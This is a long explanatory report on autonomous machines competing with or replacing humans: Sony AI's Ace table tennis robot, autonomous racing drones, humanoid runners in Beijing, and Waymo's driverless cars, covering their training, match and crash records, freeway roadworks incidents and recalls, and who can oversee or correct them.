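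Ace has to measure the ball's spin as well as its position, because spin bends the ball's flight and changes its bounce. A ball with heavy backspin can bounce backwards off the table. At professional level the ball may turn about 160 times a second, and an ordinary camera either blurs this motion or captures too few images to measure it. Ace therefore uses three event cameras, described in *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026). The cameras' pixels register only changes in brightness, with microsecond precision. Small motorised mirrors keep the flying ball in the centre of each camera's view, and a liquid lens keeps it in focus. Since the mirrors cancel out the ball's flight, most of the remaining changes in the image come from its surface turning, especially the printed logo. A neural network estimates the spin from these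 changes, and a second calculation refines the estimate by searching for the rotation that would produce the sharpest picture of the surface. This takes 3 milliseconds, and the system can do it 750 times a second. The estimated rate of spin differs by about 9% from that of a slower, more accurate method.

The policy, which has about 4.5 million parameters, then chooses the movement. For each shot, another part of the software draws one of nine skills, which combine three directions (left, middle and right) with three kinds of spin (backspin, topspin and free), and gives it to the policy as an input. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) says this variety makes Ace less predictable to opponents. Ace is also less predictable to its engineers, who know the nine options but not which one will come next.

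The policy can change the swing while the ball is in the air, and the arm receives a new target position every millisecond. Two sliding joints move the arm around the court and six rotating joints swing the racket. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) gives eight joints as the minimum for competitive shots: three to place the racket, two to angle it and three to set the speed and direction of the stroke. The centre of the racket reaches 22 metres a second, and the arm can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds. The total delay from sensing to movement is 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite human players, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026).

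### Practice in a simulator

Ace learned its rallying strokes by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. In its press release, Sony AI (2026) calls the method "model-free", meaning that it does not use equations of motion to plan each stroke. The equations are in the simulator, where the policy practises against shots based on recordings of human play. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, says the robot also plays against itself. eWeek's *Sony’s Ping-Pong Robot ‘Ace’ Is Beating Elite Human Players* puts this self-play at 3,000 hours.

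During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the policy is likely to get from its current situation, and the algorithm uses that estimate to tell good movements from bad ones. The engineers gave the critic the ball's exact position and spin from the simulator, but gave the policy only imperfect readings like those from real cameras. Ace does not need the critic during a match. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, did not expect the approach to work on a physical robot, but the policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path without being programmed to do so.

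To make the simulated ball fly like a real one, Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, calculate its acceleration **a** from three forces:

m**a** = m**g** − ½C_D ρA|**v**|**v** + C_M ρV(**ω** × **v**)

The first term is gravity. The second is drag, which slows the ball and depends on its velocity **v**, its cross-section A and the air density ρ. The third is the Magnus force, which makes a spinning ball curve and depends on its spin **ω** and volume V. Earlier models often treated the coefficients C_D and C_M as constants. Conti and colleagues let both vary with speed and spin, and fitted them to data from 277 games. This change and better models of the ball's contact with the table and racket together cut the median error in the predicted landing position by 59% compared with a standard model.

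The team found some of the simulation's errors only when Ace played stronger opponents. Its earlier model overestimated the drag on very fast shots, so smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. Conti and colleagues point out that a skilled opponent will look for and exploit such errors.

The simulated arm also had to move like the real one. Mukai and colleagues calculated that tilting the racket by 0.003 radians, about a sixth of a degree, can move the landing point by 10 centimetres. They measured how each joint responds to commands, including its delay, and reduced the average error in the simulated racket's angle to less than a third of that tilt. The policy then played on the real robot without further training there.

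### Games, matches and opponents

In table tennis, a game normally goes to eleven points and a match consists of several games. Press reports on Ace have confused the two. Bezmalinović, in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, says that Ace won one of seven matches against professionals in its first tournament. Ace actually played only two such matches and lost both, although it won a game. Sony AI itself writes that Ace won its "first game" against a professional in December 2025, but it must mean its first match.

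The tournament took place in Tokyo in April 2025, and Dürr and his colleagues reported it in *Nature* a year later. Nature Asia's summary, *Robotics* (2026), describes the five "elite" opponents as players with more than ten years' experience who trained for an average of 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against them. It also lost two matches to professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, who both play in the Japanese league. Against the elite players, Ace scored 16 points directly from its serves, while they scored a total of eight from theirs.

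In December 2025 Ace played two new elite players and two new professionals. It beat both elite players and one of the professionals, as Gizmodo's *Watch Sony’s AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players* also reports. Sony AI then arranged nine sessions of best-of-three matches against professionals between February and April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
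|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Takako Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| 26 February | Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| 4 March | Daito Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| 18 March | Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| 18 March | Shunsuke Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| 25 March | Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| 25 March | Tonin Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| 25 March | Fumiya Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
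| 21 April | Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

Ace beat seven of the eight professionals at least once. Mukai and colleagues give the count as eight out of nine. Sony AI calls all seven "ranked", though three of them had no world ranking in April 2026. Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires, but Ace won at least one match against each of the four professionals it met with umpires present. Ono, the only professional it did not beat, had the lowest career ranking of the eight.

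The rules were close to the official ones. For safety, players could not enter the robot's side of the court, and they did not change ends with the robot. Ace serves with one arm, tossing the ball from a cup on the racket's handle, which the official rules allow for players who cannot use both hands. Some of the 2026 games finished 11–10, although the standard international rules require a two-point lead.

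These results put Ace above most professionals but below the best players in the world. Hirano, who won silver medals with Japan's women's team at the Tokyo and Paris Olympics, thought it might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Her estimate fits the results in the table, where Ace won most of its matches against every woman it faced but had a mixed record against the men. Mukai and colleagues think the present hardware could beat the top-ranked man with more match data and further training, though they concede that the best players might adapt to Ace.

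### Why nobody can veto a stroke

A ball travelling at a constant 20 metres a second would cross a 2.74-metre table tennis table in 137 milliseconds. It would travel 4.6 metres in the 230 milliseconds an elite player takes to react, and about 40 centimetres in the 20.2 milliseconds Ace takes.

Human players still return such shots because they stand behind the table, the ball slows down in the air, and they start moving before the opponent hits it. Mukai and colleagues say that the flight between shots often lasts less than 0.25 seconds, but they also cite measurements of top players in which the time between one player's hit and the other's averaged 0.66 seconds.

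Suppose an engineer watches a match with a finger on a stop button. To veto a bad stroke, the engineer would have to notice the opponent's shot, predict the policy's stroke, decide that it was wrong and press the button. If the ball is in the air for 0.25 seconds, a reaction time of 230 milliseconds leaves 20 milliseconds for everything else, and a racket at full speed moves 44 centimetres in those 20 milliseconds. An average exchange leaves about 0.4 seconds, which may be enough to press the button, but the policy can still change its swing after the engineer decides. The engineer can therefore stop the arm and lose the point, but cannot block only the bad strokes.

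Ace's engineers are in the same room as the robot, but they have much the same problem as Matthias's technician has with the vehicle on Mars, because control depends on how quickly a person can respond compared with how fast things happen.

A computer could check each stroke quickly enough, for example by blocking any command that would take the racket beyond a set line. But the engineers would have to choose that line before the match, so they would control what kinds of stroke Ace could play without judging individual strokes.

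Serves are an exception, because play doesn't start until the server moves. Torrente and colleagues describe how Sony AI prepares them. An algorithm searches in simulation for racket movements that produce legal, difficult serves, a planner works out how the arm can make each movement, and a separate program checks for collisions. Expert players then face the serves on the real robot, and the team builds a library of the ones the players find difficult. Only 54% of the serves that worked in simulation worked in reality. During a match, a simple rule picks a little-used serve with a different spin from the last one, and the arm carries it out without adjusting to the ball. After each tournament, the team removes serves that tended to lose points.

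People therefore test every serve in the library before Ace uses it in a tournament. They cannot approve each rallying stroke in advance, because the policy produces it in response to a shot that nobody has hit before.

### The advantage of twelve cameras

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, thinks Ace's sensors make the contest lopsided. In *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), he says he does not want to belittle the achievement, but that Sony AI used "sledgehammer techniques" and a two-eyed human hardly stands a chance. Ace's cameras track the ball from all around the court and measure its spin directly, while players have to judge the spin from one side of the table, partly from how the opponent's racket moved.

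Spranger answers that the team kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's. He says it would be easy to build a superhuman machine that sucked in the ball and fired it back faster than anyone could return it. Data from the 2026 matches partly support him. Ace's shots were about as fast as the professionals', and it could not match their most extreme spin, so it did not win by overpowering them. But limiting the arm does not resolve Billingsley's complaint about the cameras, because a reaction time one-eleventh of a human's is a large advantage in this sport, even with an ordinary swing.

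The objection doesn't undermine the claim that a robot can beat professionals at table tennis, because the cameras are part of the robot. It matters more if the matches are meant to show that Ace wins through decision-making and tactics, as Spranger also wants. The evidence for that is weaker. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the reinforcement learning went into hitting the ball, and that tactics and strategy still have room to improve. A useful test would be to delay the camera signals by 200 milliseconds and see how many matches Ace still won.

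Unfamiliarity may also have helped Ace. Sony AI says all eight professionals were new to it in 2026. Hirano found that she could not read its intentions or put it under psychological pressure, and that it seemed to reset after every mistake. Shiomi, the only player in the table with a second session, won a quarter of her matches in the first session and none in the second. That suggests novelty was not the whole explanation, although one player is very little evidence.

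Ace also cannot play in a sports hall that lacks these cameras, so whoever runs the room can decide when and where it plays. The humanoids that played table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 were limited in the same way. They had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

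### Who controlled Ace

Sony AI controlled Ace mainly through decisions it made before each match. Its engineers limited the arm's speed and reach, and they influenced which strokes the policy learned by choosing the rewards and practice shots. They also changed the rules of the court to separate players from the arm. At first, players wore helmets, pads and glasses, and the team removed some of this equipment only as it tested the robot further and obtained safety certification. People could still switch the robot off during a match. This would protect a player who had walked too close, but it would come too late to correct a stroke.

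This is enough control for most purposes. When Ace plays a bad stroke, it usually loses a point, and nobody needs to prevent that every time. Sony AI did need to know whether any stroke the arm could physically make might injure someone, but it could investigate that without predicting rallies.

The engineers had less control over how Ace played within those limits. It tends to hit the ball earlier after the bounce than human players do, even when it would do better to move back from the table. Dürr says that this "just emerged" from training and that the team does not particularly like it. There is no line of code to correct, so the team hopes that better exploration in training will lead the policy to more human timing. The engineers can change Ace's behaviour, but they have to retrain it and then check the result.

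Ace did not learn during its matches. Its model is frozen while it plays, although Sony AI sometimes says that the robot adapts to each ball. The improvement between April 2025 and spring 2026 came from engineers, who roughly doubled the size of the policy network and added shots from earlier matches to its training. They also introduced a reward for moving into position early, and Hirano said that wherever she hit the ball, the robot seemed to be waiting there already. The engineers also corrected the physics models, fitted two stronger motors, took more than 4 kilograms off the robot's base and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

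Matthias's argument is therefore weak when applied to Ace. Nobody could predict the robot's next stroke, but Sony AI decided when and how the robot changed. If Ace had kept a dangerous habit from one tournament to the next, the company would have had time to notice it and either retrain the policy or cancel the matches.

If Sony AI sold Ace, control of the robot would be split between the company and the buyer. Hirano thinks top players would want to practise with it at their training centres. A centre that bought one would control the room, the opening hours and the off switch, but would not have the simulator or match data needed to train a new policy. The arm can reach as far as the net. If the racket hit a player who was leaning over the table for a short ball, the centre would have to explain why it let anyone stand so close, and Sony AI would have to explain why the arm could move so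 fast there.

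## Racing drones and a running humanoid

Nobody steers Ace, the table tennis robot that beats professionals, so its matches cannot show whether a robot has to be autonomous to be superhuman. Drone races in Abu Dhabi and a robot half-marathon in Beijing give clearer evidence. People steered the fastest robot in Beijing by remote control. The drones in Abu Dhabi flew themselves, but the one with the fastest lap of the January 2026 championship lost the final to a human pilot after hitting a gate.

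### From a Zurich laboratory to Abu Dhabi

Human drone racers steer through a series of square gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat champions at this. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, who had practised on the track for a week. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. It lost eight of the other ten races because it hit a gate or the other drone, and two because it was slower.

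The Zurich team had the advantage of supplying the drone. Before the races, it also corrected its simulator using motion capture, a set of external cameras that track a drone's exact position. TU Delft (2025) points out that at the Abu Dhabi championship in April 2025, the organisers designed both the drone and the track. They also banned external tracking at every stage and allowed only one forward-facing camera and a set of motion sensors.

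TU Delft's drone won the time trial for autonomous drones there, then beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. The indoor course was two laps of eleven gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives the drone's best time in the knockout rounds as 16.59 seconds, while no human finished in under 19. The university announced a top speed of 95.8 km/h, but the later paper gives 28.23 metres a second, or about 102 km/h.

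The tournament is good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of reliability. The Delft drone raced each champion once, and the official results list no finishing time for either drone in the final. Autonomous drones in general had not overtaken the champions, as two other autonomous entries lost to human pilots in the quarter-finals. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes an entry that took podium places at the event although it reached only 43.2 km/h in the time trial.

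### How the Delft drone flies

The drone first has to work out where it is. Its camera takes 90 pictures a second, a neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate, and another program finds the gate's corners. The software has a map of where every gate stands and how large it is, so it can calculate the drone's position from where the corners appear in the picture. The calculation that Bahnam and colleagues describe depends on a preloaded map, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone had none. A Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing a prediction against new measurements, then combines the calculated position with readings from the motion sensors.

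The Delft policy receives 24 numbers, including the drone's position, speed, tilt and the location of the next gate. It returns four motor commands, one for each propeller, 500 times a second. Swift's policy output a thrust and rate of turn, as a human pilot does, and a conventional controller converted these into motor commands. The Delft policy commands the motors directly, so it can take them from zero to full power in two thousandths of a second. Its network has three layers of 64 artificial neurons and roughly 10,000 parameters, compared with 4.5 million for Ace.

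The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. The main reward at each time step *k* was for getting closer to the next gate:

r = λ · min(dₖ₋₁ − dₖ, v_max Δt)

Here dₖ is the distance to the centre of the gate, Δt is the length of the step and λ is the weight given to progress. The second term caps the reward, so a policy gets nothing extra for approaching the gate faster than v_max. The engineers lowered this cap when they wanted a slower, safer policy. They also subtracted points for crashing, for passing a gate off-centre and for losing sight of the next one. One early policy switched the motors between minimum and maximum power so violently that they overheated, so the team added a penalty for sudden changes. As with Ace, the engineers could change behaviour they disliked only by adjusting the training and running it again.

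The team trained six policies during the competition, each named after its best time in whole seconds. The most reliable, M23, completed 88% of its 43 flights, but its best time was slower than the best human times in the knockout. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of its seven flights. Seven flights are too few for a precise failure rate, and both crashes came from a sensor problem that the team then corrected. Still, Bahnam and colleagues found a clear trade-off between speed and reliability across the six policies. The team flew M17 in the quarter-final and the faster M16 after that. Nobody could steer the drone away from a gate during a race, but the team decided beforehand how much crash risk to accept.

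The simulator predicted the policies' finishing times closely. It was less reliable for predicting how often they would crash, because it did not model errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

### Why a fast policy crashes

The result was different at the January 2026 championship, where a human pilot won. TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, flew the fastest lap of any competitor, human or machine, at 12.032 seconds, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones*. Its drone then met Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion, in a best-of-nine final. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. With the score at four races each, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

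Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim had also fallen during the contest but had carried on. The way these policies learn helps explain the difference. In the Delft simulator, a practice run ended as soon as the drone hit a gate, so the policy got no practice at recovering. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise say they did not train Swift to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and fly on if the drone still works. If TII Racing trained its drone similarly, touching a gate would have put it in a situation its training had not covered.

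A policy can also fail before the drone hits anything, because it treats the drone's estimated position as exact. In hard turns, the forces and vibration on the Delft drone exceeded its accelerometer's 16 g limit, and the readings became wildly wrong. The filter then estimated the wrong position, and the policy gave commands suited to that position. To correct this, the team compared the readings with a physics model of the drone and used the model's figures whenever the two disagreed too much. The drone crashed in two of the four flights without this correction and completed all three flights with it.

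A loose camera cable caused similar trouble by corrupting many of the images. The drone could still finish the course with half its images corrupted. On a flight with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next. Changes in lighting can have much the same effect. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the track looks different from how it looked in training, and Al Shehhi reported the same weakness in her team's drone.

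High speed leaves little time to correct any of these errors. At 28 metres a second, a drone travels 31 centimetres between camera images. It covers about 6 metres in the 220 milliseconds an expert pilot takes to react, so a person watching with a stop button could do little to save it.

The Delft team varied most of the simulated drone's physical properties by 40% or more during training to prepare the policy for unexpected conditions. The real drone kept flying when the forces on it differed greatly from the standard model. Al Shehhi's team also trains with disturbances, but she said the team still discovers some problems only after a flight.

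The Delft team could foresee disturbances from other drones, but in April 2025 its drone could not detect them and flew into a slower one during a race between four autonomous drones. In January 2026 the same laboratory won the top multi-drone race, according to DroneDJ. The weakness was therefore specific to one version of the system. Another four-drone race at the same event ended with two drones clipping gates almost at once and a third spiralling off the course.

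The AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest founded by the US defence company Anduril, made the course less predictable by not telling teams in advance exactly where the gates would be. All the teams flew identical drones. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that a Kazakh team's fully autonomous drone took off at full speed in the semi-final and smashed into the first gate. A Czech team's drone, also fully autonomous, flew much more slowly. It looked for one gate at a time and flew through it so cautiously that the team's chief executive compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner. It came ninth of fifteen and qualified for the final.

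### The Beijing half-marathon

On 19 April 2026, more than 100 teams entered humanoid robots in a half-marathon in Beijing's E-Town district. Lightning, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor, won after covering the 21.1 kilometres autonomously in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 a month earlier. The Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) also reports that a second Honor robot, under remote control, finished in 48:19.

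The scoring favoured autonomy, so the faster robot did not win. *Who is Winner?* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) explains that the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, so the faster robot's 48:19 counted as about 57:59. Any multiplier above roughly 1.05 would have put the autonomous robot ahead. The organisers wanted to encourage research on autonomous navigation, which about 40% of the entrants used.

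Those times show that superhuman performance does not require autonomous navigation, since a robot steered by people beat the human record by nine minutes. But they are not enough to conclude that people steer better than software, because each robot ran once and the autonomous one lost time in a fall. Honor's other two autonomous medallists, at about 51 and 53 minutes, also beat the human record.

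Even the steered robot had some autonomy. A person with a remote control cannot move every joint of a running humanoid, so software presumably handled the stride and balance of both machines. An operator chose the steered robot's path, while software chose the autonomous robot's. If the steered robot had run into a marshal, an investigator could have asked what the operator did with the controls. For the autonomous robot, the investigator would have had to ask about the software, the testing and the decision to enter it in the race.

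Robots classed as autonomous could also get human help. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that the winner hit a barricade near the finish and fell, and that staff helped it up. The rules allowed autonomous teams to intervene in four kinds of situation, according to Li (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) required remote-control operators to stay in their vehicles unless getting out was absolutely necessary. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded battery changes, rule violations and penalty time. The comparison with Kiplimo is therefore only of times over the same distance, because robots could have their batteries changed during the race.

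People had helped the robots much more in the first race, in April 2025. Teams could replace a worn-out robot for a ten-minute penalty, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town*. Yan (2026) recalls in *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* that most of the robots could hardly move without remote control and that operators guided them throughout. Only six of the 21 robots finished, and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, more than three times as long as Lightning a year later. Speed, reliability and autonomy all improved within that year, so they are easy to mistake for a single property.

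### Sprint records in August

Humanoids soon broke human records over shorter distances too. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots also beat the men's records in the 400 metres, 1,500 metres and high jump. These results add to the evidence of robots' speed, but a sprint time doesn't show how much a robot did autonomously.

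The day before the final, a robot finished in 8.86 seconds but had trouble stopping. It hit the padded barrier and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the fall raised harder questions than the record did (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). He asked whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. These abilities matter more than top speed to anyone standing near a robot.

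Another winner at the Games, Tien Kung Omni, took a 400-metre title for smaller robots. Its engineers had designed it to swing its arms like a human sprinter, but after training in simulation it ran with its hands held up near its face. Han Gang, one of the engineers, explained in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that rapid arm swings overheat the shoulder joints and use energy that the robot needs to finish. The company could explain the posture afterwards but had not predicted it, even on a flat track with no opponent to react to.

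## Waymo's driverless cars: safer on average, barred from freeways

The racing drones and running humanoids performed on closed courses, where a crash mostly damaged the robot. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis on public roads. They have a much better crash record than human drivers, but California banned them from its freeways in November 2026 because they kept driving into roadworks.

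### Who does what during a ride

The car's on-board computer uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to decide when to steer, brake and accelerate, without needing approval from anyone outside the car. The passenger picks a destination and can ask the car to pull over, but cannot drive. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that Waymo offered three free rides to a rider who had expected to die when a car drove into closed roadworks.

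When a Waymo car cannot interpret something, such as a lane that may be closed, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the car's camera views and answers the question or suggests a path, according to a 2024 Waymo blog post. The onboard system keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. A remote driver would instead steer the car from a distance. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has drafted requirements for both jobs (California DMV, 2025). Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time for roughly 3,000 cars. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer prefers to call the cars "highly automated" because so many people work behind the scenes, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

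Remote assistance is too slow for emergencies. At 65 mph, a car travels 290 metres during a ten-second exchange with an assistant. Assistants can also be overloaded when many cars need help at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for help with dark traffic lights that the answers came late, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited.

Waymo has far more control than the passenger or the assistants. It owns every car, supplies the driving software, and decides on which roads and in what weather the fleet may drive. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the whole fleet off fast roads that were likely to flood. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall notice Waymo filed with the federal regulator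 NHTSA, describes these changes and covers 3,791 cars. In a recall of this kind, Waymo changes the software or the permitted roads without sending any car to a garage, and it has no outside owners to notify.

### How researchers compared the crashes

The best outside evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police.

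Companies and people report different things, so the researchers could not simply compare reported crashes per mile. Until a rule change in 2025, a company had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, including a third of those that injure someone. So the researchers started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place.

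For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but generally not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. They counted 159 crashes, or 22%. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, and were driverless in 64 of those.

Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles is about 1.3 per million miles. A 68% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. Chance could plausibly have put Waymo's count anywhere from 49 to 82, and even 82 would be 59% below the human figure. The effect of the researchers' judgment is harder to estimate. If they left out crashes that ordinary drivers would have reported, they made Waymo look safer than it is.

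Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It shows 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (about three, where the human benchmark predicts 58). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and sorts the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where crashes between vehicles that injured someone were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the human benchmark for any of the eleven types.

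The three comparisons are not independent. They all use crash reports from the companies and mileage data from Waymo, and they cover many of the same miles. The IIHS comparison adds outsiders' judgment about which crashes to count. The results by city also show how much the findings depend on the choice of benchmark.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, compared with people | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark per million miles | Waymo: reduction in injury crashes |
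|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 4% more | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |

Waymo's figures show its largest reduction in San Francisco, but the IIHS study found a rather modest one there. Some of the difference is because Waymo's column counts only crashes with injuries. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The benchmark also matters, because Waymo's injury rate is similar everywhere, while its estimate of the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

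Waymo weights that estimate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it to account for unreported injury crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, though Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. The Austin result is weak evidence by itself, because Waymo began only limited service there in 2024 and IIHS had data from few miles of driving.

Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so a record from several years partly describes versions no longer in use. Waymo's rivals do not publish their driverless mileage, so we can't tell whether they are as safe. Cruise's cars were in 50 of the reportable crashes, which could be a good or terrible record depending on how far they drove.

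None of this evidence covers freeways. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets only. The IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo first offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025.

### Into the roadworks

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and entered active roadworks. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. SFist (2026) reported that the company stopped freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los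 Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

The recall that followed covered 3,871 cars. From 16 June Waymo installed software that was better at recognising roadworks, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in them. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that still drove into roadworks. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway driving resumed from 25 June, although Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

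On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it.

California's DMV responded by banning Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman calls the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. The DMV dated the order to 11 November in its statement to KQED and in an email to Newsweek, described in Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), but the news broke on 17 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways,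 Including LA* (2026) adds that the order restricts Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and carrying passengers. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the other cities that had them. Waymo's cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

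On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns hand signals. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

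The number of freeway incidents is slightly uncertain. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the recall notice for at least eight between 1 October and 6 November. Three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after Waymo updated its software on 6 November. Those three may be the Burlingame cars, but if so, the dates don't match. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

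Waymo could control these cars in every way an owner could want, but it could not reliably predict what they would do. Although it could install new software on the whole fleet within two weeks, it could not be sure the software would work on the next set of traffic cones. It could count only on the cruder measure of keeping the cars off freeways.

### One fault in thousands of cars

School buses provide the clearest example of how a fault spreads through a fleet. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to two software features that caused it only in combination. An existing feature kept the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August then changed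 how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. As a result, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

All 3,067 cars with that release could make the same mistake. Waymo's engineers identified it in October, after they noticed more cars passing school buses, and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had failed, because most of the known violations came after the fix.

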